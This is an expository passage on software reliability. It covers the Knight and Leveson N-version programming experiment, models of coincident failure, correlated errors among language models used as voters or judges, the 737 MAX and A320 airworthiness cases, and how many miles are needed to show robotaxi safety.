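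In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for a simple anti-missile program. It reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor, producing 241 results in the process. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each received 15 practice cases and then had to submit a program that passed 200 random tests. Each program faced different tests so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from every version. Nine versions came from Virginia and 18 from Irvine.

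Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a much more heavily tested program. A version failed if any of its 241 results was wrong or if it crashed. By this strict standard the versions were very good. Six never failed, and the worst got more than 99% of the inputs right. But there were 1,255 inputs on which at least two versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127:

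| Versions failing on the same input | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 126 |
| 3 | 343 | 0.5 |
| 4 or more | 361 | 0.001 |

To test whether chance could explain the difference, they calculated

*z* = (*K* − *nP*)/√[*nP*(1 − *P*)],

where *n* is the number of inputs, *P* is the probability under independence that at least two versions fail on the same input, and *K* is the number of times this happened. The result measures how many standard deviations the count lies from its expected value. Anything above 2.33 would have led them to reject independence at the 99% level, and they got 100.51.

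Writing the versions at different universities made no obvious difference to how often they failed together. One Virginia version failed on 323 inputs, and all of them were among the 936 on which one Irvine version failed. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would probably never have failed on the same input.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be either 0 or 180 degrees. This omission made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and all 37 failures occurred on inputs that also made the first version fail. About half of the 45 faults in the experiment involved two or more programs. Knight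 and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, or that common mistakes may be the ones most likely to survive testing.

The experiment also showed a benefit of N-version programming. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a majority vote among three versions was, on average, about an order of magnitude more reliable than a single version, with roughly 40 failures per million inputs compared with 700. If the versions had failed independently, the average for three would have been about one per million. Reliability also varied widely, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

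### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that the experiment measured careless classroom programming, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their versions failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, while those in an earlier experiment by Kelly failed on 27%. They admit that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose, and that possibility weakens the comparison.

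Knight and Leveson are more convincing when they answer the claim that UCLA had obtained different results. Avizienis and Lyu had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults that they removed from six versions before acceptance. But programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether failures coincide. Nobody had tested whether the UCLA versions failed independently. NASA researchers did test 20 versions from a larger project, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, and according to Knight and Leveson, the NASA researchers also rejected independence. Kelly was a member of that team.

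Avizienis and Lyu also objected that the program was small, with a six-page specification, while their own at UCLA had 64 pages. Knight and Leveson replied that both programs were tiny by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left less room for the versions to differ. They conceded that using student programmers is a real limitation of all these experiments, including their own. Littlewood and colleagues describe one of the few experiments with professional programmers, by Anderson and colleagues. In it, a second version masked about 70% of the main program's failures, which was useful but far from complete protection.

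Joseph raised a different objection, which deserves more credit than Knight and Leveson give it. They counted a failure whenever most of the versions in a group failed, even if the wrong answers were all different. A voter can detect that kind of failure because no answer has a majority. Knight and Leveson reply that a system which gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a rocket, which can't stop safely in flight, but less so of the railway signals around Gothenburg, which ran two programs and turned red whenever their outputs differed. If a machine can stop safely, two versions that give different wrong answers may still keep people safe.

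Knight and Leveson concluded only that the versions of this program did not fail independently, and that other programs might behave differently. They advised against relying on N-version programming in critical systems if the safety calculation assumed independence.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown that programs can fail together even when their programmers neither copy each other nor make the same mistake. They considered every program that competent teams might write for a given specification, and defined *θ*(*x*) as the proportion of these programs that fail on input *x*. *θ* is near 0 for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

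Now pick two programs at random. For a particular input, knowing that one program fails tells us nothing about the other, so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*) × *θ*(*x*). The probability that both fail on an input drawn from ordinary use is the average of this square over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[*θ*²] = E[*θ*]² + Var(*θ*).

E[*θ*] is the average failure probability of one version, and its square is the probability that two versions both fail if they fail independently. Var(*θ*) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard.

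Suppose 1% of inputs have *θ* = 0.1 and the rest have *θ* = 0. One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, which is 100 times the 0.000001 expected under independence. The variance of *θ* accounts for the other 0.000099. When one version fails, the input must be among the hard 1%, where the other version fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.001.

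In this example, a majority of three versions fails with probability 0.00028, so adding two programs reduces the chance of failure by less than a factor of four. If every team would make the same mistake, with *θ* equal to 1 on some inputs and 0 on the others, extra versions don't help and the system behaves like Ariane's two identical units. Voting can even increase the chance of failure: on an input with *θ* = 0.6, a majority of three fails 65% of the time, and the figure rises towards 100% as more versions are added.

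The model is hard to use in practice. To estimate *θ* for one input, an engineer would need many separately written programs, but a real project has two or three. The formula also gives an average over all the pairs that teams might have written, but a manufacturer needs to know about its own pair. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers can't multiply two failure rates together and must measure the finished system instead. Even this may be impossible for life-critical software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can confirm independence at the very low failure rates required.

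### Making the versions different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's teams differ only by chance. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider a manager who makes the teams work differently, for instance by giving them different programming languages or testing methods. Each method now has its own difficulty function, *θ*ᴀ for method A and *θ*ʙ for method B, and

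P(both fail) = E[*θ*ᴀ]E[*θ*ʙ] + Cov(*θ*ᴀ, *θ*ʙ).

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. This happens if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would.

In the earlier example, suppose each method has trouble with 1% of inputs and fails on a tenth of those. If the hard inputs are the same for both methods, the joint probability is 0.0001 as before. If half of them are shared, it falls to 0.00005. If none are, the two versions never fail together. To do as well as independent versions, the methods can share only 1% of their hard inputs, or one input in 10,000 overall. Teams solving the same problem would have to be very different to achieve that.

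Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from Knight and Leveson's data and found it positive. They found a negative covariance in data from another experiment, in which the researchers had planted the errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative example rather contrived, and note that establishing it took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other. They still recommend using different methods if the methods are equally good, because two versions are then no more likely, on average, to fail together than two versions from a single method. There is no such general result for a majority vote among three versions. A much worse second method can cancel the benefit of using different methods.

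Airbus put different software in the redundant flight computers of the A320, A330 and A340, although certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because separate teams would have had to restrict conversations between software and system engineers, and it considered those conversations an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Ariane 501 is a good argument for Boeing's position, because the missing trajectory was a mistake in the requirements. Airbus's experience somewhat supports using different software, since up to 2001 there were no public reports of a catastrophe caused by a software design fault in such systems. However, nobody knows how the same aircraft would have done with one well-tested program.

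### AI models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it easier to produce extra versions of a program. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog Shape of Code, observes that people are again generating many programs from one specification. Developers also use one model to check another's answers, a practice known as *LLM-as-judge*. Knight and Leveson's question of whether failures are independent applies to both practices, and recent measurements have produced results similar to theirs.

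*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models. This makes it harder to choose a model to check another's answers, because the strongest available models are the obvious candidates.

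*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. For human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The formula that reduced 100 robotaxi runs to about one also shows that three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones. With a human correlation of 0.2, they would be equivalent to 2.1. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 20% chance and it happens, they are wrong by the same amount without sharing any misconception. GPT-4o is also an old model, but the finding about accurate models gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

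*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the clearest failure of voting. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors explain part of this gap, but a vote that includes weaker models might lose to the best one even without them. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, about the same as the 98.7% expected from 15 random guesses if each question had four options.

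The 87% applies only to questions on which the models had already failed, so it doesn't mean that a checker misses 87% of another model's mistakes. To find out what a checker misses, a developer has to test it on that model's mistakes, because the checker's overall accuracy can be misleading.

Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and a checker with 95% accuracy answers the same questions. If the checker's errors were independent of the model's, it would be wrong on only about five of those 100 questions. If it instead repeats 40 of the model's mistakes and makes 10 elsewhere, comparing the answers reveals 60 mistakes and raises 10 false alarms. A checker with 85% accuracy that works differently, perhaps by looking up the relevant law, might repeat only 15 of the model's mistakes and make 135 elsewhere. Comparing answers would then reveal 85 mistakes, but someone would have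 to deal with 135 false alarms.

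## Approving and grounding an aircraft type: the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A320

When an approved aircraft design is defective, authorities must decide how much evidence they need before grounding the whole fleet. The Boeing 737 MAX stayed in service for 135 days after its first fatal crash, and authorities grounded it only after a second. In November 2025, they ordered repairs to about 6,000 Airbus aircraft before the next flight because one of them had dropped about 100 feet, leaving 22 people with minor injuries.

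### From design approval to airworthiness directive

Type certification starts when the manufacturer applies for it. The manufacturer and the authority settle which rules apply, normally those in force on the application date, and the authority adds special conditions for features that those rules do not cover. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule, by calculation, laboratory test, simulator session or test flight. When the authority accepts the results, it issues a type certificate.

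For computers and other systems, the manufacturer also estimates how often each failure might happen and how serious it would be. A failure with "major" effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, should happen less often than about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for "hazardous" failures and once in a billion hours for "catastrophic" ones, which would normally destroy the aircraft. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure.

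The authority must also check that the aircraft built match the design. It approves the factory's quality system, and each new aircraft gets an airworthiness certificate once it conforms to the approved design and is fit to fly. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 that had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The design included those bolts, so this was a unit fault, but the factory could have left them out of other aircraft too. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel until mechanics had inspected them.

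Manufacturers must report dangerous failures discovered in service. If the aviation authority finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) prints this rule at the head of its directives, including *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) on the A320. The legal test in the United States concerns the class, so the FAA justifies its action in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) by finding that the condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft "of the same type design".

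### Cars and automated driving

Under a 1966 law, American car makers themselves certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards. The regulator can buy cars and test them afterwards, but no standard specifies how well an automated driving system must drive.

European countries approve types of car in advance, much as aviation authorities approve types of aircraft. In 2022 the European Union adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer must present a safety case, submit to an audit of how it manages safety, and report on the vehicles in service. As adopted, the rules limited approval to small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year.

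Since 2021, the United Nations has had a narrower regulation for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to the UN's forum on vehicle rules for a vote scheduled for June. If adopted then, the regulation would enter into force in early 2027 at the earliest. The working party also prepared a parallel text for countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States.

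### How MCAS came to depend on one sensor

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that first received its type certificate in 1967. Boeing applied to amend that certificate, so parts of the old design did not have to meet the newest rules. It also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training.

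The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At a high *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the engine housings produce lift of their own, which makes the control column easier to pull as the aircraft nears a stall. The rules require the force needed to pull the column to increase steadily, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down.

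In the first design, MCAS acted only in sharp turns at high speed. It needed two signals, a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed. A slow aircraft can approach a stall at normal g-force, so Boeing removed the g-force condition. Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because a tail has less effect at low speed. If the pilots corrected the movement and the angle of attack still read high, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

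The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. The g-force condition had been a partial check on that sensor, since a false angle alone would not have triggered MCAS in level flight. Without that condition, a false reading from one sensor could activate a much stronger version of MCAS. The House committee found that a Boeing engineer had asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

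### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", and at that level the rules allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. The rating depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond, which the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) listed in a September 2019 report. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement, pull back on the column, trim the aircraft to relieve the force, and follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if necessary. It expected them to react within about three seconds.

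In the simulator sessions that supported this rating, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor failure that could trigger it. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots had to work out which of several alarms mattered while the nose kept dropping. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this result.

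The pilots also lacked a warning, included in the approved design, that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software mistake, the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional display, about a fifth of the fleet. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020.

### How the change escaped review

The FAA lets qualified employees of a manufacturer check compliance on its behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. Delegation on this scale is normal, because the FAA has too few specialists to check a whole airliner.

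Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a small addition to an existing trim system. According to the inspector general, Boeing did not send certification documents describing the 2016 redesign to the FAA. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign because they took part in the test flights. The FAA engineers certifying the system, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed, said they did not know about it. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the training officials to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. Airlines therefore bought the aircraft, and pilots flew it, without knowing it had MCAS.

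An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. But more FAA involvement might not have been enough to catch the problem, because, as the NTSB noted, Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed the FAA's own guidance. An engineer with all the documents might have accepted Boeing's hazard rating, or might have asked why such a powerful system relied on only one sensor.

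### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that its left angle-of-attack sensor read 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. Replacing the sensor would have fixed this unit fault and made that one aircraft fly normally again, but every MAX had a design fault that let its MCAS flight-control software act on a bad sensor reading.

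On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that told crews how to recognise the problem and switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. The directive did not name MCAS. The FAA then estimated the danger with its usual risk method for airliners, which in outline is a multiplication:

expected crashes = flight hours × sensor failures per hour × P(crash if the sensor fails).

The result, dated 3 December 2018, was an estimated 15.4 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. The FAA expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft. Over a life of roughly 30 to 45 years, that is one crash every two or three years, and about 2,900 deaths in all.

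Illustrative figures show how such a number arises. If 4,800 aircraft each fly 100,000 hours, they fly 480 million hours in total. If a sensor fails in this way once every 320,000 hours, crews will face 1,500 failures. If one crew in 100 loses control, 15 aircraft will crash.

The last of these inputs is the hardest to estimate and matters as much as the others. Two crews had already faced the fault on the Lion Air aircraft. The first, flying the evening before the accident, had help from a third pilot in the cockpit and landed safely, while the second crashed. Two flights are far too few to establish a rate, and the first was examined so closely only because the second crashed. But they were the only real cases, and they fit a failure rate of one in two much better than one in 100. At one in two, the same calculation gives 750 crashes.

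The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it expected its directive to reduce the risk until Boeing delivered new software, which it thought would take some months. The estimate of 15.4 crashes was compatible with that decision because most of them lay decades ahead, in a much larger fleet. Only about 350 aircraft were flying over the next 97 days, and their share of the total was about 0.01 crashes, or a 1% chance of one crash. Using the illustrative figures above, the FAA should have expected about one bad sensor in that period, and whether it would cause a crash depended almost entirely on the crew.

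On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 began to give a false reading just after take-off from Addis Ababa. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, as the FAA's directive instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser back by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died, which brought the death toll from the two 737 MAX crashes to 346.

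### Grounding and return to service

China grounded its MAX aircraft the next day, and EASA followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA still argued that it had no basis to ground the aircraft. It grounded the fleet on 13 March, after refined satellite data and a part from the wreckage showed that the two accidents were similar.

The inspector general reported in 2023 that some FAA engineers in Seattle had recommended grounding the 737 MAX earlier. One had roughly estimated a 25% chance of another crash within 60 days if nothing changed. FAA managers did not act on the estimate because it was unfinished and lacked detailed flight data. Such data could reasonably have changed the estimate, but the estimated risk was more than 13 times what the FAA's guidelines allowed, so it would have had to fall a great deal for continued flight to look acceptable.

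The MAX stayed on the ground for 20 months. On 18 November 2020 the FAA allowed it to fly again, provided that operators first carried out several changes:

- They installed new flight-control software. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.
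- They installed software that makes the sensor-disagreement warning work on every aircraft, and moved some of the stabiliser's wiring.
- They tested the sensors on each aircraft and flew it once before carrying passengers.
- Their pilots trained in a simulator, which Boeing had tried to avoid from the start.

With two angle-of-attack sensors, the MAX's software can detect a disagreement but can't identify which sensor is wrong. It doesn't need to, because the aircraft can safely fly the rest of the flight without MCAS. When EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, it also got Boeing to commit to developing a third source of angle-of-attack data, calculated from other measurements.

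In December 2020 the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to give the FAA full information about safety-critical systems, including any that can act without a pilot's command, and the FAA has to approve the manufacturers' employees who work on its behalf. The act also ordered a review of the assumptions that manufacturers make about pilots. In 2019 the FAA had taken over issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft from Boeing, and it returned part of that work to the company only in September 2025.

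### The JetBlue upset and the ELAC computers

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising from Cancun to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces the NTSB's records, lists the altitude loss as about 100 feet. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the movement, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

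The A320 has no mechanical link between the pilots' sidesticks and the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Two *elevator aileron computers* (ELACs) normally control pitch and roll, supported by three computers of a different kind. The upset of the JetBlue A320 lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* by the French investigators at BEA. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes JetBlue's report to the FAA, in which mechanics identified the second ELAC as the cause, replaced it and found no further faults.

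Replacing that computer would have been enough if it had simply been broken, but Airbus also looked at the design and suspected the software, version L104, running on a type of computer called ELAC B. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) had listed L104 as a new improvement. It was part of a programme to raise safety above the required standard, so a safety upgrade may have introduced the hazard to the fleet.

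On 28 November, Airbus told operators to remove L104 before the next flight, and EASA and the FAA made this compulsory the same day. EASA feared that in the worst case, an uncommanded movement of the elevators could break the aircraft's structure. Its directive took effect at the end of the following day, except that operators could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work.

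### Which aircraft had the suspect software

EASA's directive applied to all A319, A320 and A321 aircraft of the listed models, but only those in "Group 1" needed repair. This group consisted of aircraft with L104 and one of the configurations listed in Airbus' alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025). The list covered all aircraft in the newer A320neo family. It covered older A320-family aircraft only if they had upturned wingtips called sharklets, or a particular setting of the function that reduces the load on the wings.

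Airlines could find these aircraft in their records because Airbus gives every modification a number. Three numbers covered the installation of L104, and others covered the wingtips and the load setting. Mechanics then confirmed the result by reading the part numbers of both ELACs. Computers with part number 3945129118 or 3945128224 had L104, but only the first type could accept new software through a data connection, so mechanics had to replace the second.

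The FAA counted 2,007 aircraft on the US register to which the directive applied, of which about 550 were in Group 1. The directive forbade owners of the rest to install L104 in a way that would bring their aircraft into Group 1, which could otherwise have grown while mechanics were repairing the aircraft already in it. The number of affected aircraft varied greatly even between airlines with similar fleets. Daleo, in *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, reports 144 at Frontier and six at United.

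Under the alert, most operators were to install the previous version, L103+. On computers that accept new software, a mechanic loads it into one ELAC, reads back the part number to check the result, and repeats the process on the other. Airbus allowed three working hours for the job. L103+ was already certified and had a record in service, and Airbus considered all versions before L104 unaffected, so engineers didn't have to write, test and get approval for a repair while thousands of aircraft waited. There was also precedent for changing ELAC versions by directive. A rule published by the US Department of Transportation mentions a 2003 directive that replaced version L80 with L81 on some A319s and A320s.

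Industry sources quoted in The National's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* expected about two-thirds of the affected aircraft to need only the brief return to older software. Hundreds might have to wait for new hardware, possibly for weeks. The work went faster for most airlines, and by 1 December fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed modification (Airbus, 2025). As ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* points out, the whole type was never grounded, since A320s without L104 kept flying.

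Going back to L103+ also meant losing whatever L104 had improved, so Airbus announced changes to the pilots' documents. Older software is a safe choice only if the hazard it brings back is smaller than the one it removes, and L103+ had at least been safe enough to be certified.

### Doubts about solar radiation

In its first public statement, Airbus (2025) said that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt flight-control data. A high-energy particle can strike a chip and change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which engineers call a *single-event upset* or bit flip. Radiation is stronger at cruising altitude than on the ground, and flight computer designers have planned for bit flips for decades.

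However, the sun was quiet that day. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, found Airbus's wording "somewhat puzzling" because their data showed only normal radiation for that altitude. Belgium's space-weather centre, SIDC, reaches a similar conclusion in *Single Event Upset* and thinks a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more plausible. Solar storms are occasional and partly predictable, so airlines could protect the fleet by flying lower or staying on the ground until one passed. Cosmic rays arrive all the time, so any aircraft with L104 would be exposed on every flight.

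A solar storm on 11 November, after the JetBlue flight but before the directive, briefly raised radiation at cruising height to almost ten times its normal level. The directives mention no second upset. The lack of one is weak evidence against the radiation theory, because an hour at ten times the normal level adds only nine hours' worth of normal exposure, and the fleet had been flying with L104 for many months.

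The case for a bit flip rests mainly on elimination. According to SIDC, Airbus tested various explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but a bit flip. This can't establish the cause if the right explanation wasn't among those considered. Direct proof is unlikely because a neutron that flips a bit leaves no trace, as the physicist Matthew Owens explains in a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Was the Airbus A320 Recall Caused By Cosmic Rays?*.

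It is also unclear how a software change could help against radiation. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, wondered whether the L104 software came with different hardware or contained a new rule that acted on a value sensitive to corruption. He suspected the hardware because some computers had to be replaced, but Airbus's alert allows a simpler reading, that those computers could not accept new software on board. His second explanation fits the repair better. Particles strike computers running either version equally often, but the older software may ignore or correct the damage.

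Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes how software can recover from corrupted data. On the landing-gear system of the Airbus A380, he and his colleagues stored three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits reversed. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from the others. He suspects that L104 introduced a function that lacked such protection and that the other computers did not cross-check, but he calls this a guess. Airbus told the BBC that its remedy refreshes the corrupted value too quickly for it to affect the controls. That account is consistent with his suspicion but does not identify the value.

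If Daniels is right, the two ELACs were a weaker safeguard than they appeared. A particle strikes only one computer at a time, whereas on Ariane 501 both units received the same fatal input. A second computer should therefore be a good defence against a particle strike, but only if it checks the first one's output before the elevators move.

Something similar happened to Qantas Flight 72 in 2008, when an Airbus A330 dived twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three data units sent false angle-of-attack readings, and according to SIDC, two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart could get past the flight computers' filter. As on the MAX, a fault in one unit exposed a flaw in software that the whole fleet shared, although this aircraft had three sources of data. SIDC reports that the investigators thought a bit flip caused by radiation extremely unlikely, while Astronomy's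 *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025) presents it as a possible cause.

The NTSB was still investigating the JetBlue flight when Daniels wrote in May 2026, and he noted that Airbus had released nothing further. On 8 July 2026 EASA replaced its emergency directive with a permanent one, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which still described a malfunction of the computer only as a "possible contributing factor" and did not mention radiation. It keeps the ban on L104 in Group 1 aircraft but also permits later versions that Airbus approves, so the fleet doesn't have to stay on L103+.

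### How much evidence stopped each fleet

The authorities acted on much less evidence against the A320 than they had had against the MAX in December 2018:

| | 737 MAX | A320 family |
|---|---|---|
| First event | 189 deaths | 22 minor injuries |
| Time until the authorities acted to stop the aircraft | 135 days, after 157 more deaths | 29 days |
| Knowledge of the cause at that time | Faulty sensor and MCAS, known since November 2018 | Suspected software, uncertain trigger |
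| Aircraft stopped | about 390 | about 6,000 |
| Remedy | New software, wiring and training | Earlier software, or a replacement computer |
| Time until most could fly again | 20 months or more | A few days |

A single upset gives only a rough idea of how often upsets will occur. If aircraft with L104 had flown 10 million hours by the time of the JetBlue flight, the best estimate would be one upset per 10 million hours, but the 95% confidence interval would run from one per 400 million hours to one per 1.8 million. At the best estimate, 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day would have another upset about every seven months. At that rate, they would stay within the limit of one catastrophe per billion hours only if no more than one upset in 100 ended in a crash. A single case in which the autopilot happened to recover could not show that crashes would be that rare.

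EASA did not need to settle the matter, because waiting would have been riskier than returning to L103+ and would have saved little money. The FAA put the labour cost at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for all 550 in the United States, excluding parts and lost flights. Grounding the MAX, by contrast, cost Boeing and the airlines billions of dollars. No earlier MAX software had a safe version of MCAS, so the FAA could not offer operators a quick way back into the air. Its directive to pilots was a cheaper option, but it relied on the same assumption about crews that had already proved wrong once.

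The MAX disaster may also have made regulators more cautious, but the A320 case is weak evidence of that. Better evidence would come from a suspected fault that could not be fixed by returning to an earlier version, so that regulators had to choose between grounding the aircraft for months and issuing pilots another warning.

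## How many miles show that a robotaxi fleet is safe

A robotaxi fleet that has driven a million miles without killing anyone may still be far more dangerous than human drivers, because only about one person dies per 92 million miles driven on American roads. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is more than enough miles to show that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but too few to show the same for deaths.

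### The 275-million-mile calculation

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go without a death to show that they are at least as safe as that. They treat every mile as an independent trial with the same probability *F* of a death. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, *n* must be large enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of getting that far:

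(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *F*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*F* = 2.996/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

The approximation works because ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F* when *F* is tiny. Since −ln(0.05) is nearly 3, the 95% upper limit on the rate of any rare event that hasn't happened in *n* trials is about 3/*n*. After a million miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is therefore 3 per million miles, or 275 times the human rate.

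A fleet can fail this test even if it is safer than human drivers. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one person dies, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for two more demanding goals, and for injuries and crashes as well as deaths:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
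|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a 20% improvement on human drivers, with 80% probability | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by driving alone before putting them on sale. Waymo's fleet is much larger. It drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), so it can cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, though 11 billion would still take half a century. But the cars drive these miles with passengers on board and pedestrians around. If they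 were five times as deadly as human drivers, about 15 people would die before the fleet reached 275 million miles.

### Failure rates too low to test

Aviation sets a much stricter target. Operators would need 3 billion flight hours without a catastrophe to show, from flights alone, that an airliner has fewer than one per billion hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day would take 171 years to fly that long.

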